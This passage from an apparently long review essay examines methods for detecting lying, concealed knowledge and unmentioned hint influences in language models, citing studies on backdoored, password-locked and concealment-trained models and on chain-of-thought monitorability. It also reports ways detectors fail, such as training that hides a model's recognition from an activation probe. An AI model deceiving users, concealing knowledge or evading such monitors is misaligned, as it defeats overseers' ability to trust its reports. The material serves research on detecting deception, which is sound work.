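One text said that Easter Island's ecosystem was suffering from the effects of something. Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, but its final ones included "climate" and "disease". GPT-2's early predictions were common words such as "the" and "in".

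This evidence is weaker than evidence from an intervention, because the lens may misrepresent early layers, especially in Pythia. If the lens shows brackets at an early layer, that doesn't mean the model is predicting brackets as the next word. The experiment shows that the activations develop differently, but it doesn't identify which differences affect the result.

One reason to expect such differences is that training rewards a model for predicting text well without directly constraining how it does so. If several sets of weights give similar predictions, training can settle on any of them, depending on the model's design and random starting point.

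A single model can also have several mechanisms for one behavior. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M uses different routes for subject-verb agreement depending on the sentence. When the subject comes immediately before the verb, the model can choose the verb form without attention. When other words come between them, one route carries the subject's grammatical number directly to the last word before the verb, while another carries it through the word after the subject. An accuracy score for agreement combines the results of all these routes.

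### How behavior and interventions divide the work

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses a definition from the philosophy of science under which one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, a good behavioral experiment already identifies a cause. Changing "signed" to "arrived", for example, shows that the choice of verb affects the next word, but finding the activations that produce this effect requires changes inside the model.

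Interventions also depend on behavioral experiments. Hanna and Mueller could look for relevant features only because they had a contrast that separated the two readings, and they used the unambiguous sentences to determine which tokens to compare. Behavioral tests also show how widely an effect occurs, which matters because researchers usually find a circuit in one or two models using a few kinds of sentence. Researchers should therefore use behavioral tests to establish the effect, rule out simple explanations and show where it occurs, and then use interventions to test a specific proposal about its cause.

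The table applies the three tests of validity to the main experiments on this basis.

| Experiment | Do controls exclude simpler explanations? | Does the result generalize? | Do interventions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Often, with crossed designs and nonsense sentences, but many templates are repetitive | Agreement does, across many languages, while other rules vary more | Yes for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with little evidence here for other rules |
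| Garden-path sentences | Largely, if the controls vary the verb, the comma and the local word sequence | Across many open models, though answers to questions vary | Yes in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but the circuits are incomplete |
| Agreement attraction | Yes, if researchers compare both verb forms and vary the attractor | With prepositional phrases, but not reliably with relative clauses | Partly in Pythia-70M, where the selection of the subject is unexplained |
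| Structural priming | Partly, since models could still copy a sequence of word classes | Unevenly across structures and individual sentences | Yes in Llama 2 13B, but the shared representation may not be a hierarchy |

When behavioral evidence and an intervention disagree, either may be misleading. Forcing GPT-2's subject heads to attend to the wrong noun had a modest effect, and the model's predictions still favored the true subject. It is more likely that the researchers had missed some of what tracks the subject than that GPT-2 fails to track it. An intervention gives more reason to doubt a behavioral conclusion when it succeeds and supports a different explanation. For example, removing a misplaced plural signal reduces errors that had looked like a failed search for the subject.

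## Behavioral signs of lying and concealed knowledge

Experiments on syntax have advantages that experiments on deception often lack. For a garden-path sentence, linguists agree on the correct structure, adding a comma gives a matched control, and researchers have a clear reason to expect higher surprisal if a model has adopted the wrong reading. When a chatbot gives a false answer, researchers often don't know whether it had the right one available. They seldom have an honest version of the same response for comparison, and no known measurement rises whenever a model lies. Shah and colleagues argue that whether surprisal is a suitable linking hypothesis depends on the task and has to be tested.

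### Four sources of a false answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Ignorance:** the model has no information about the capital and guesses.
- **Error:** it has learned something false, or has the right information and fails to use it.
- **Instructed lying:** it normally answers "Canberra", but the prompt tells it to lie.
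- **Unprompted deception:** it normally answers "Canberra", but misleads the user in pursuit of some goal although nobody asked it to.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition excludes ignorance and consistent errors without requiring any claim about intent, but it can still count an answer as a lie when the prompt merely confused the model.

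Unprompted deception is the hardest case to label. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave three open models scenarios with conflicting incentives and asked for correct answers. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, read the reasoning and answers and judged 11–57% of the responses deceptive on one benchmark and 8–27% on another. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, but they are still judgments about a text. Most experiments use instructed lies because they are easier to label, but the results may not carry over to unprompted deception. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues in which detectors that used activations or log probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie than on prompted lies.

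### Token probability as a sign of deception

Researchers have used token probabilities directly to look for deception. Asad and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response:

average token probability = (1/T) × Σ P(token | preceding tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. If deceptive responses use less predictable words, their average should be lower. The researchers also asked each model how likely its answer was to be true. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, this reported belief distinguished deceptive responses from others with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.88, and token probability did worse. Token probability did better than reported belief for GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, but that comparison included only 33 deceptive responses. The relationship between token probability and the models' stated confidence also had no consistent direction.

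This is a weak test of surprisal because it uses the average token probability over the whole response, including the reasoning. If one token in a 100-token response falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls by only 0.008. Garden-path researchers look at the disambiguating word for the same reason. The closest equivalent here would be to compare the surprisal of the false detail with that of the same detail in an honest response.

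A model's reported belief can also fail to reveal false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average. For one of the two, reported belief and token probability were both close to chance at identifying the false answers.

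### Reasoning tokens and the cost of lying

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Psychologists attribute this to cognitive load, the demand a task places on reasoning and memory. A liar has to recall the truth, suppress it, choose something else to say and watch for whether the listener believes it.

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar sign of extra effort in models that write out a reasoning trace before their final answer, using the number of tokens in the trace as a counterpart to human response time. They cite a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, which found that models use more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer. This makes the comparison reasonable, but it also means a high count may only indicate a hard question.

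Morales and colleagues gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions required the model to apply a rule, others were about facts such as how most people define fraud, and the rest were about what someone should do. A standing instruction told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter", who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Each model answered every question many times under each instruction.

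The models largely followed the first two instructions, choosing the right answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to tell the truth and a wrong one 96–98% of the time when told to lie. The analysis left out the exceptions.

| | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens, truthful compared with lying | 10.3% fewer | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
| Reasoning tokens, truthful compared with indifferent | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |
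| Reasoning tokens, indifferent compared with lying | No significant difference | No significant difference | 29.4% more |
| Correct answers when indifferent | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

Truthful answers used the fewest reasoning tokens in all three models. The figures for Gemma exclude responses with no reasoning, which made up 28.4% of its responses when truthful, 5.8% when lying and 8.2% when indifferent.

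Indifferent answers used more tokens than truthful ones in every model. Morales and colleagues had predicted that indifferent answers would use the fewest, since someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out.

This is weaker evidence against the cognitive-load explanation than it seems, because the models did not behave indifferently. Random choice would give 25% correct answers, so Gemma's 11.9% suggests that it often identified the correct answer and avoided it, as a liar would. GPT-OSS mostly answered correctly. The instructions also conflicted, because each question came with a request to think carefully, step by step. At least one GPT-OSS trace mentions the contradiction.

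The cognitive-load explanation is then left with one successful prediction, that lying takes more tokens than telling the truth. Several other explanations make the same prediction, and Morales and colleagues discuss most of them:

- A truth-teller has one option to choose, while a liar has three. In some traces, the models went back and forth among the wrong options or ranked them by how convincing they were.
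- The role of a liar takes more interpretation. Qwen asked itself whether the instruction applied to the answer or only to the role-play.
- Lying conflicts with the models' training to be honest. Some traces wondered whether the instruction was a safety test.

The traces quoted in support of each explanation are anecdotes, but two changes to the design would help to separate the explanations. First, the researchers could give each question only two options, so that a lying model that has found the right answer has only one wrong option left. If the extra tokens disappeared, they probably came from choosing among wrong options. Second, the researchers could ask the model to "mark an option that is false", without mentioning lying. This requires the same search and the same choice, but the answer is honest. If it used as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens would be due to the task rather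 than to dishonesty.

The existing data partly test whether choosing among wrong options explains the extra tokens. For Gemma, lying used 22.7% more tokens than telling the truth on rule-based questions but only 1.6% more on factual ones, which was not significant. The factual questions also had three wrong options, so choosing among them can't have added many tokens. But lying on these questions also meant suppressing a truth, so the small difference is just as hard to explain by cognitive load.

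These results are all group averages for answers to the same questions. An auditor usually has a single response, and a truthful answer to a hard question may well use more tokens than a lie about an easy one. Morales and colleagues did not try to classify individual responses. Classifying them by length might work for Qwen, whose truthful responses were mostly much shorter than the rest, but a 10% difference like Gemma's is unlikely to be enough.

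Morales and colleagues also cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in which four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, wrote longer reasoning traces when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. Trace length can also be measured for some closed models, since OpenAI's API reports the number of reasoning tokens but not the text. However, a capable model could perhaps learn to control the length of its reasoning.

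### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs of a lie in a model's answers to later questions. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and some had no right answer ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). They asked each question right after the model's statement, resetting the conversation to that point before asking the next. A logistic regression then used the answers to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie.

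The method resembles structural priming because an earlier statement affects how a model responds to unrelated text. One version also uses surprisal. It replaces each answer with log P(yes) − log P(no), the surprisal of "no" minus the surprisal of "yes". The table shows AUCs for detectors that used only the questions without a right answer. The researchers trained these detectors on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell and did not retrain them for the other settings.

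| Type of lie | Using yes-or-no answers | Using log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies like those in training | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Lies that serve a goal, such as making a sale | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Instructed lies by other models | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The log probabilities helped considerably with lies about one topic and lies that serve a goal, where the shift was apparently too small to change many answers. They did not help with agreement, where both versions were close to chance.

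Despite its high score, the detector seems to respond to a tendency to go on lying that the context has already established, rather than to the lie itself. Its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next responses. It could raise a false alarm when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the estimated probability of lying stayed low, so the detector could easily miss a single lie by an otherwise honest model.

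### Looking for concealment in ordinary text

An auditor may not know which topic a model is hiding, and so may never ask the right question. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) therefore looked for traces of concealment in unrelated text. They trained or prompted models to hide what they knew about one topic, such as athletes or wars. They then had the models write short stories and tested whether a classifier could identify which stories came from models that were concealing knowledge.

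A classifier detected models trained to conceal knowledge with about 98% accuracy. But those models also wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training. Prompting models to conceal knowledge left their writing largely intact, and the classifier's accuracy was about 63%, compared with 50% by chance, on models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. The classifier usually failed when it had been trained on other models and other topics.

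The classifiers did no better than chance at detecting prompted concealment in Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when trained on stories by the same model. Using a larger classifier didn't help. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy fell as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. A simpler reading is that larger models are better at applying a narrow instruction only where it applies. Writing a short story doesn't require a model to hide what it knows about athletes, so a model that follows the instruction exactly would write no differently.

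Ashok and colleagues also tried Pacchiardi's follow-up questions in this setting, and the detector wrongly flagged the ordinary version of Llama 3 70B as a concealer. Pacchiardi and colleagues designed the method for use just after a suspected lie, so this error shows a limit on where it applies and doesn't contradict their results.

### Inconsistent answers

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested whether 16 models would deceive without being prompted to. For each problem, they listed facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. In half the problems, one link was missing, so the answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the same chain, which also contained the gap.

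A model that says yes to the long question and no to the short one contradicts itself. Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as what the model believes and the long one as what it chooses to express, by analogy with the finding that people are more likely to answer simple questions truthfully. A second score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains:

bias = log [accuracy on complete chains / accuracy on broken chains]

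A positive score means the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook them. Contradictions and bias generally increased as the chains grew longer, and models with more contradictions also tended to have more bias.

The design has a correct answer and a matched control, which most deception experiments lack, but its sign of deception is doubtful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that contradictions alone could come from a lack of ability, but argue that contradictions and bias together are strong evidence of deception. A simple model without a hidden aim could produce both. Suppose it checks chains of up to 10 people perfectly, and for longer chains assumes 90% of the time that no link is missing. It gets 90% of the long complete chains right and 10% of the long broken ones, so its bias is log 9, or about 2.2 with natural logarithms. Because it answers the short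 questions correctly, it contradicts itself in 90% of the long broken problems. Wu and colleagues also asked reversed questions, which corrects for a preference for the word "yes", but not for the assumption that the chain is complete.

### Unstable answers

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive action in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. They paraphrased the dilemma, sampled new answers or added random noise to the model's activations. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's activations.

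Some of this difference would arise even if deception itself had no effect on stability, because the models favored honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning. If a model chose the honest option at random 80% of the time on every dilemma, new samples would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. A detector that relied on instability could therefore flag any unusual answer. A good control would be choices with no moral content in which the model picks one option equally rarely. The models were also recommending deception to someone else, which isn't the same as deceiving the user.

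Yuan and colleagues varied how much models reasoned and found that more reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty. Morales and colleagues told a model whether to be honest and found that it reasoned more when lying. These results are compatible because the experiments manipulated different variables, but a long reasoning trace can't be a general sign of lying if longer reasoning also leads to more honest choices.

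Yuan and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to read reasoning traces, cut off before they revealed the decision, and predict the outcome. It identified about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. They describe the second figure as no better than chance, but the traces did contain a useful signal. If Gemini had to choose between the two outcomes, it wrongly predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces, so in a sample split evenly between honest and deceptive traces, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be right.

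### The Concealed Information Test

Psychologists can test whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime without asking whether the suspect is lying. In the Concealed Information Test, which goes back to work by David Lykken in 1959, an examiner presents a true detail among plausible alternatives. If the thief took a ring, the list might be a watch, a ring, a camera, a necklace and a coin. The examiner measures a brain response or a bodily response, such as a change in the skin's electrical conductance. A person who recognizes the ring should respond to it more strongly than to the rest. An innocent person has no reason to, so their strongest response should be to the ring about one time in five.

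The decoys are a matched control, and the examiner knows the correct answer. The test can reveal recognition but can't establish guilt or dishonesty, because a witness would also recognize the ring.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this test to activations. The model reads a question with its answer options, and Dingeto records the activation *x* at the last token of each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, he calculates the average difference between the correct option and the decoys:

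*w* = average of (*x* of the correct option − mean *x* of the decoys)

For a new question, each option's score is *x* · *w*, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognizes. The method is therefore a trained classifier, not a behavioral probe, although its labels come from the model's own honest answers. As few as 10 questions were enough to find a usable direction.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method recovered the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance was 0.25. On questions the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. The gap between these two ranges matters more than the comparison with chance, because it excludes cases where the wording of the options gives away the answer.

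The method also worked on models trained to conceal knowledge, with an accuracy of 0.93 on one that revealed what it knew only after being given a password. In another test, accuracy on one model fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. That was about the same as for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method could therefore help auditors tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have it.

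An intervention supports this interpretation. Adding the direction *w* to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore uses this information, though the intervention failed about 81% of the time.

Dingeto then compared activations with behavior, measured by the model's output probabilities, on a harder task. All the answers were wrong, and a detector had to separate those where the model was hiding the right answer from those where it had none to hide. The table shows AUCs for two models that other researchers built. Circuit breaking is a safety method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics.

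| Detector | Password-locked model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the options only | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Internal (activations) | 0.892 | 0.848 |
| Behavioral (output probabilities) | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Combined | 0.929 | 0.899 |

Activations did better on one model and output probabilities did slightly better on the other. On both models, the combined detector scored about 0.04 higher than the better of the two, so each source contains some information that the other lacks.

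Dingeto explains that these two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made the concealment visible in the output. In a separate experiment on Gemma 2 9B, he compared concealed answers with honest ones. As the wrong answers became more confident, the behavioral AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal AUC stayed near 0.95. The behavioral scores in the table may therefore be too high for a model that conceals well.

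Training can also defeat the internal method. When Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition as well as its answers, accuracy fell to 0.34, close to its score on unknown questions, even though the model kept its knowledge. The method that detects concealment also needs the original, untampered model, which an outside auditor may not have. The clearest unlearning result comes from a single training run.

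### Knowledge that output probabilities miss

A model can fail to express what it knows even when nothing gives it a reason to hide it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters or fewer about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as a ranking:

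knowledge = share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher

An answer could be scored by its probability, by the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or by a classifier trained on activations. When asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, and almost zero to "Volvo Buses". Answer probabilities ranked 3 of the 8 answer pairs correctly, the "True" probabilities ranked 5, and the classifier ranked all 8.

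Across the three models, the classifier's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

High surprisal at the correct answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. How much the models knew is less certain, because the classifier learned from about 2,000 labeled questions of the same four types and might have picked up general patterns in them. For example, a manufacturer's name often appears in the name of its product, which would favor "Volvo Buses" over "BMW". Such patterns could have helped the classifier even on the test questions, which were new to it.

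Hidden knowledge in this sense isn't concealment. Liu, Casper and colleagues (*Cognitive Dissonance*, 2023) examined disagreements between outputs and classifiers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used "deception" only for cases where the classifier was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and found many such cases in only one of three datasets. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. Combining them improved accuracy in four of six tests, much as it did for Dingeto. The simplest explanation is that outputs and classifiers draw on partly different information, so they can disagree without any intent to deceive.

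### A proposed surprisal test for concealed knowledge

The following experiment is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It combines the decoys of the Concealed Information Test with the 2×2 design used for minimal pairs. One factor is whether the fact is known or unknown, and the other is whether the instructions call for openness or concealment.

The researcher invents two sets of facts and trains two copies of a model, each on one set. Each fact appears in only one copy's training, so the researcher can use the other copy as a control for the same words. Suppose one fact is that a thief stole a compass from a museum. The decoys are "lantern", "violin" and "teapot", which should match "compass" in frequency and number of tokens. The researcher first checks that the copy trained on this fact can identify the compass whatever the order of the options, and that the other copy performs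 at chance.

Each copy then receives either an open instruction to share what it knows or an instruction to conceal anything it knows about the theft. The instruction must not name the compass, because repeating a word can change its probability. After a neutral beginning such as "The thief left the museum with a", the researcher measures the surprisal of each of the four nouns:

advantage of the truth = average surprisal of the decoys − surprisal of the true detail

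| | Open instruction | Concealing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | 4.5 bits | −1.5 bits |
| Fact unknown | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The copy that never learned the fact still favors "compass" by half a bit, perhaps because ordinary text mentions stolen compasses more often than stolen teapots. Subtracting this baseline leaves a knowledge effect of 4 bits under the open instruction and −2 bits under the concealing one, so the interaction between knowledge and instruction is 6 bits.

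The −2 bits would reveal knowledge just as well as a positive number, because a model that doesn't know the truth can't selectively avoid it. Gemma's 11.9% of correct answers was suspicious for the same reason. If the true detail remained more likely than the decoys despite the instruction to conceal it, it would be leaking into the output. If the effect were close to zero, the model might have hidden its knowledge successfully. But the average could also be zero because some facts leak and others are suppressed, so the analysis should include the absolute size of each fact's effect, compared with the same measure for an untrained fact.

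Telling the model to conceal something unrelated, such as the date of a concert, would show whether any talk of secrecy changes the probabilities. Applying Dingeto's method to the same items would show whether the activations contain signs of recognition even when the output shows no effect. The hardest test would be to train the model to conceal the theft, with no instruction in the prompt. Detectors of prompted lies have often failed when training replaced the instruction, and a surprisal test that worked only with instructions would mostly measure how the model follows them.

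## Cues that change an answer without being mentioned

In the experiments on lying, researchers start from a fact the model may be hiding. They can also add a cue that influences the model's answer and check whether its reasoning trace mentions the cue.

### The hint experiment

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. They then repeat the question with a hint that favors another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the trace mentions the professor:

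mention rate = influenced answers whose trace mentions the hint / all influenced answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put biases into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the models' explanations never mentioned the features that had swayed them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

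As in structural priming, a controlled change in the context reveals an influence on the output. However, the prime "A dog brought a bone to a girl" gives a speaker no reason to prefer one sentence structure, whereas an expert's opinion is some evidence about the right answer. Switching to C may therefore be reasonable, and the experiment tests only whether the trace includes the reason for the switch.

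Some switches would also have happened without the hint. If a model answers C 10% of the time without the hint and 30% of the time with it, about a third of its C answers with the hint would have occurred anyway. A trace that doesn't mention the professor may be accurate in those cases. Researchers can measure this share by running each question many times with and without the hint.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

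Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that always favored a wrong answer. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young scored the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, Young accepted any trace that matched a list of phrases, such as "professor believes", and had three other models judge only the rest.

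| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone accessed the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
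| All text hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows why the methods give different results. Nearly every trace passed the second test, which required just a mention of the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds.

Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B came first by the phrase-based method and seventh by Sonnet's judgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A mention rate therefore depends on the hint and the scoring method as well as the model.

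Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for keywords. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and 0.0% of its final answers. The averages across all 12 models were about 87.5% and 28.6%. Young describes this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, which leaves little reason to discuss a professor afterwards.

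### Preferences that a model has to infer

An AI agent may pick up a user's unstated preferences from emails or a browsing history. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts containing cues about a user's preference. One scenario is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. An explicit cue summarizes the preference in prose, while an implicit cue gives the model raw material from which it must infer the preference. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

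Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model followed a cue without stating such a decision:

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the trace for 40% of those, the rate of unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

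All 15 models stated the decision more often for explicit cues than for implicit ones, and more often for cues in the user's message than for cues in a tool's output. They adopted cues without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the cues were in a tool's output than in the user's message, and about 5 points more often on average when the cues were implicit than explicit. Implicit cues are harder to read, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between implicit and explicit cues, which remained among cues that the models had rated as about equally clear.

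These rates don't show how often a cue changed an answer. Each scenario has cues for two opposing sides, so a model that ignored the cues but always picked a side would match them about half the time. Depending on the condition, 43–58% of answers matched the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but chance matches still count as unverbalized adoption. If tool outputs influence models less, more of the matches there are accidental, and in those cases there is no decision to follow the cue for the trace to report. Comparing how often a model takes the liberal side after a liberal cue and after a conservative one would remove the accidental matches.

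Access to the traces also did little to help an outside monitor. GPT-5.6-Luna, asked to detect tailored answers, achieved an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 in the four conditions. Access to the trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUC when the cue was in the user's message, and made no reliable difference when the cue was in a tool's output.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Many researchers call a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may only be incomplete. A short text can't describe everything in a large computation, and the steps that it does describe may still have helped to produce the answer. They applied other tests to traces that omitted the hint, mainly from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

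- They replaced the whole trace with "...". If the answer changed, the trace had mattered. This happened for more than 20% of traces in many settings, and for 60% in one.
- They trained the model to unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that mattered.
- They sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces.

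The third result only weakly supports their view. If each trace has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *c* be the trace the model writes without the hint and *c*ₕ the trace it writes with the hint:

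direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, *c*) − P(hinted answer | no hint, *c*)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, *c*ₕ) − P(hinted answer | no hint, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the new trace, 25% with only the hint and 40% with only the new trace. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably positive in all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. When metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

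The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But the results of the first two tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces that contained no words from the hint.

A trace can therefore affect an answer without naming the hint or revealing why the model favored that answer. For example, a hint could lead a model to write a bad argument for C, and that argument could then make C more likely. The hint would have a large indirect effect through the trace, but a reader of the trace would learn nothing about the hint.

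One side of this dispute uses "faithful" to mean that a trace contributes to the answer, and the other to mean that it discloses what shaped the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, recommend testing separately whether a trace reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behavior. The mention rate is still the more useful measure for finding undisclosed influences, though whether a step affects the answer matters more when looking for a faulty step in an argument.

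### Locating a hint's influence by resampling

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tracked a hint's influence through a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each chose a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the trace's first sentence, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

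The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less frequent when the model had seen a hint.

Part of the gradual rise may be unrelated to the hints, because any trace that ends in C probably contains more and more support for C as it goes on. Transplanting traces that reached C without a hint would show how much of the rise is specific to hinted reasoning.

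*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the final answer, even when the model had already chosen the suggested answer without the cue. The answer apparently depended less on any particular step when a cue was present.

The influence has been harder to find in activations. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B hints from an authority and copied activations from runs without the hint into runs with it. In seven tests, they found no compact set of activations that restored the original answer more in cases where the model had switched than in matched controls. About 73% of the traces mentioned the authority, but without knowing the mechanism, they could not check whether the mention described how the hint had worked. They note that a compact mechanism may still exist.

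### Steps that leave no text

A model's written trace can't show reasoning that the model completes before it writes anything. To measure this reasoning, researchers give the model multi-step problems and make it answer immediately.

In Hagendorff and Fabi's *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025), models indicate their answer by the language of their first word. One item asks the model to respond in another language, such as Italian, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, then gives it an unrelated task. The model has to compare the sums and choose a language before its first output token. GPT-4.5 did best of 18 models, with about 75% correct on 4,000 items.

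English was never the correct language in the main test. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore reversed 800 items so that English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this result as evidence against shortcuts, but a model that nearly always answers in English would also do well on the reversed items. If each model's scores on the two versions were averaged, a model that ignored the problem would score 50%, whichever language it preferred.

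Other tests require models to combine facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of these two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones.

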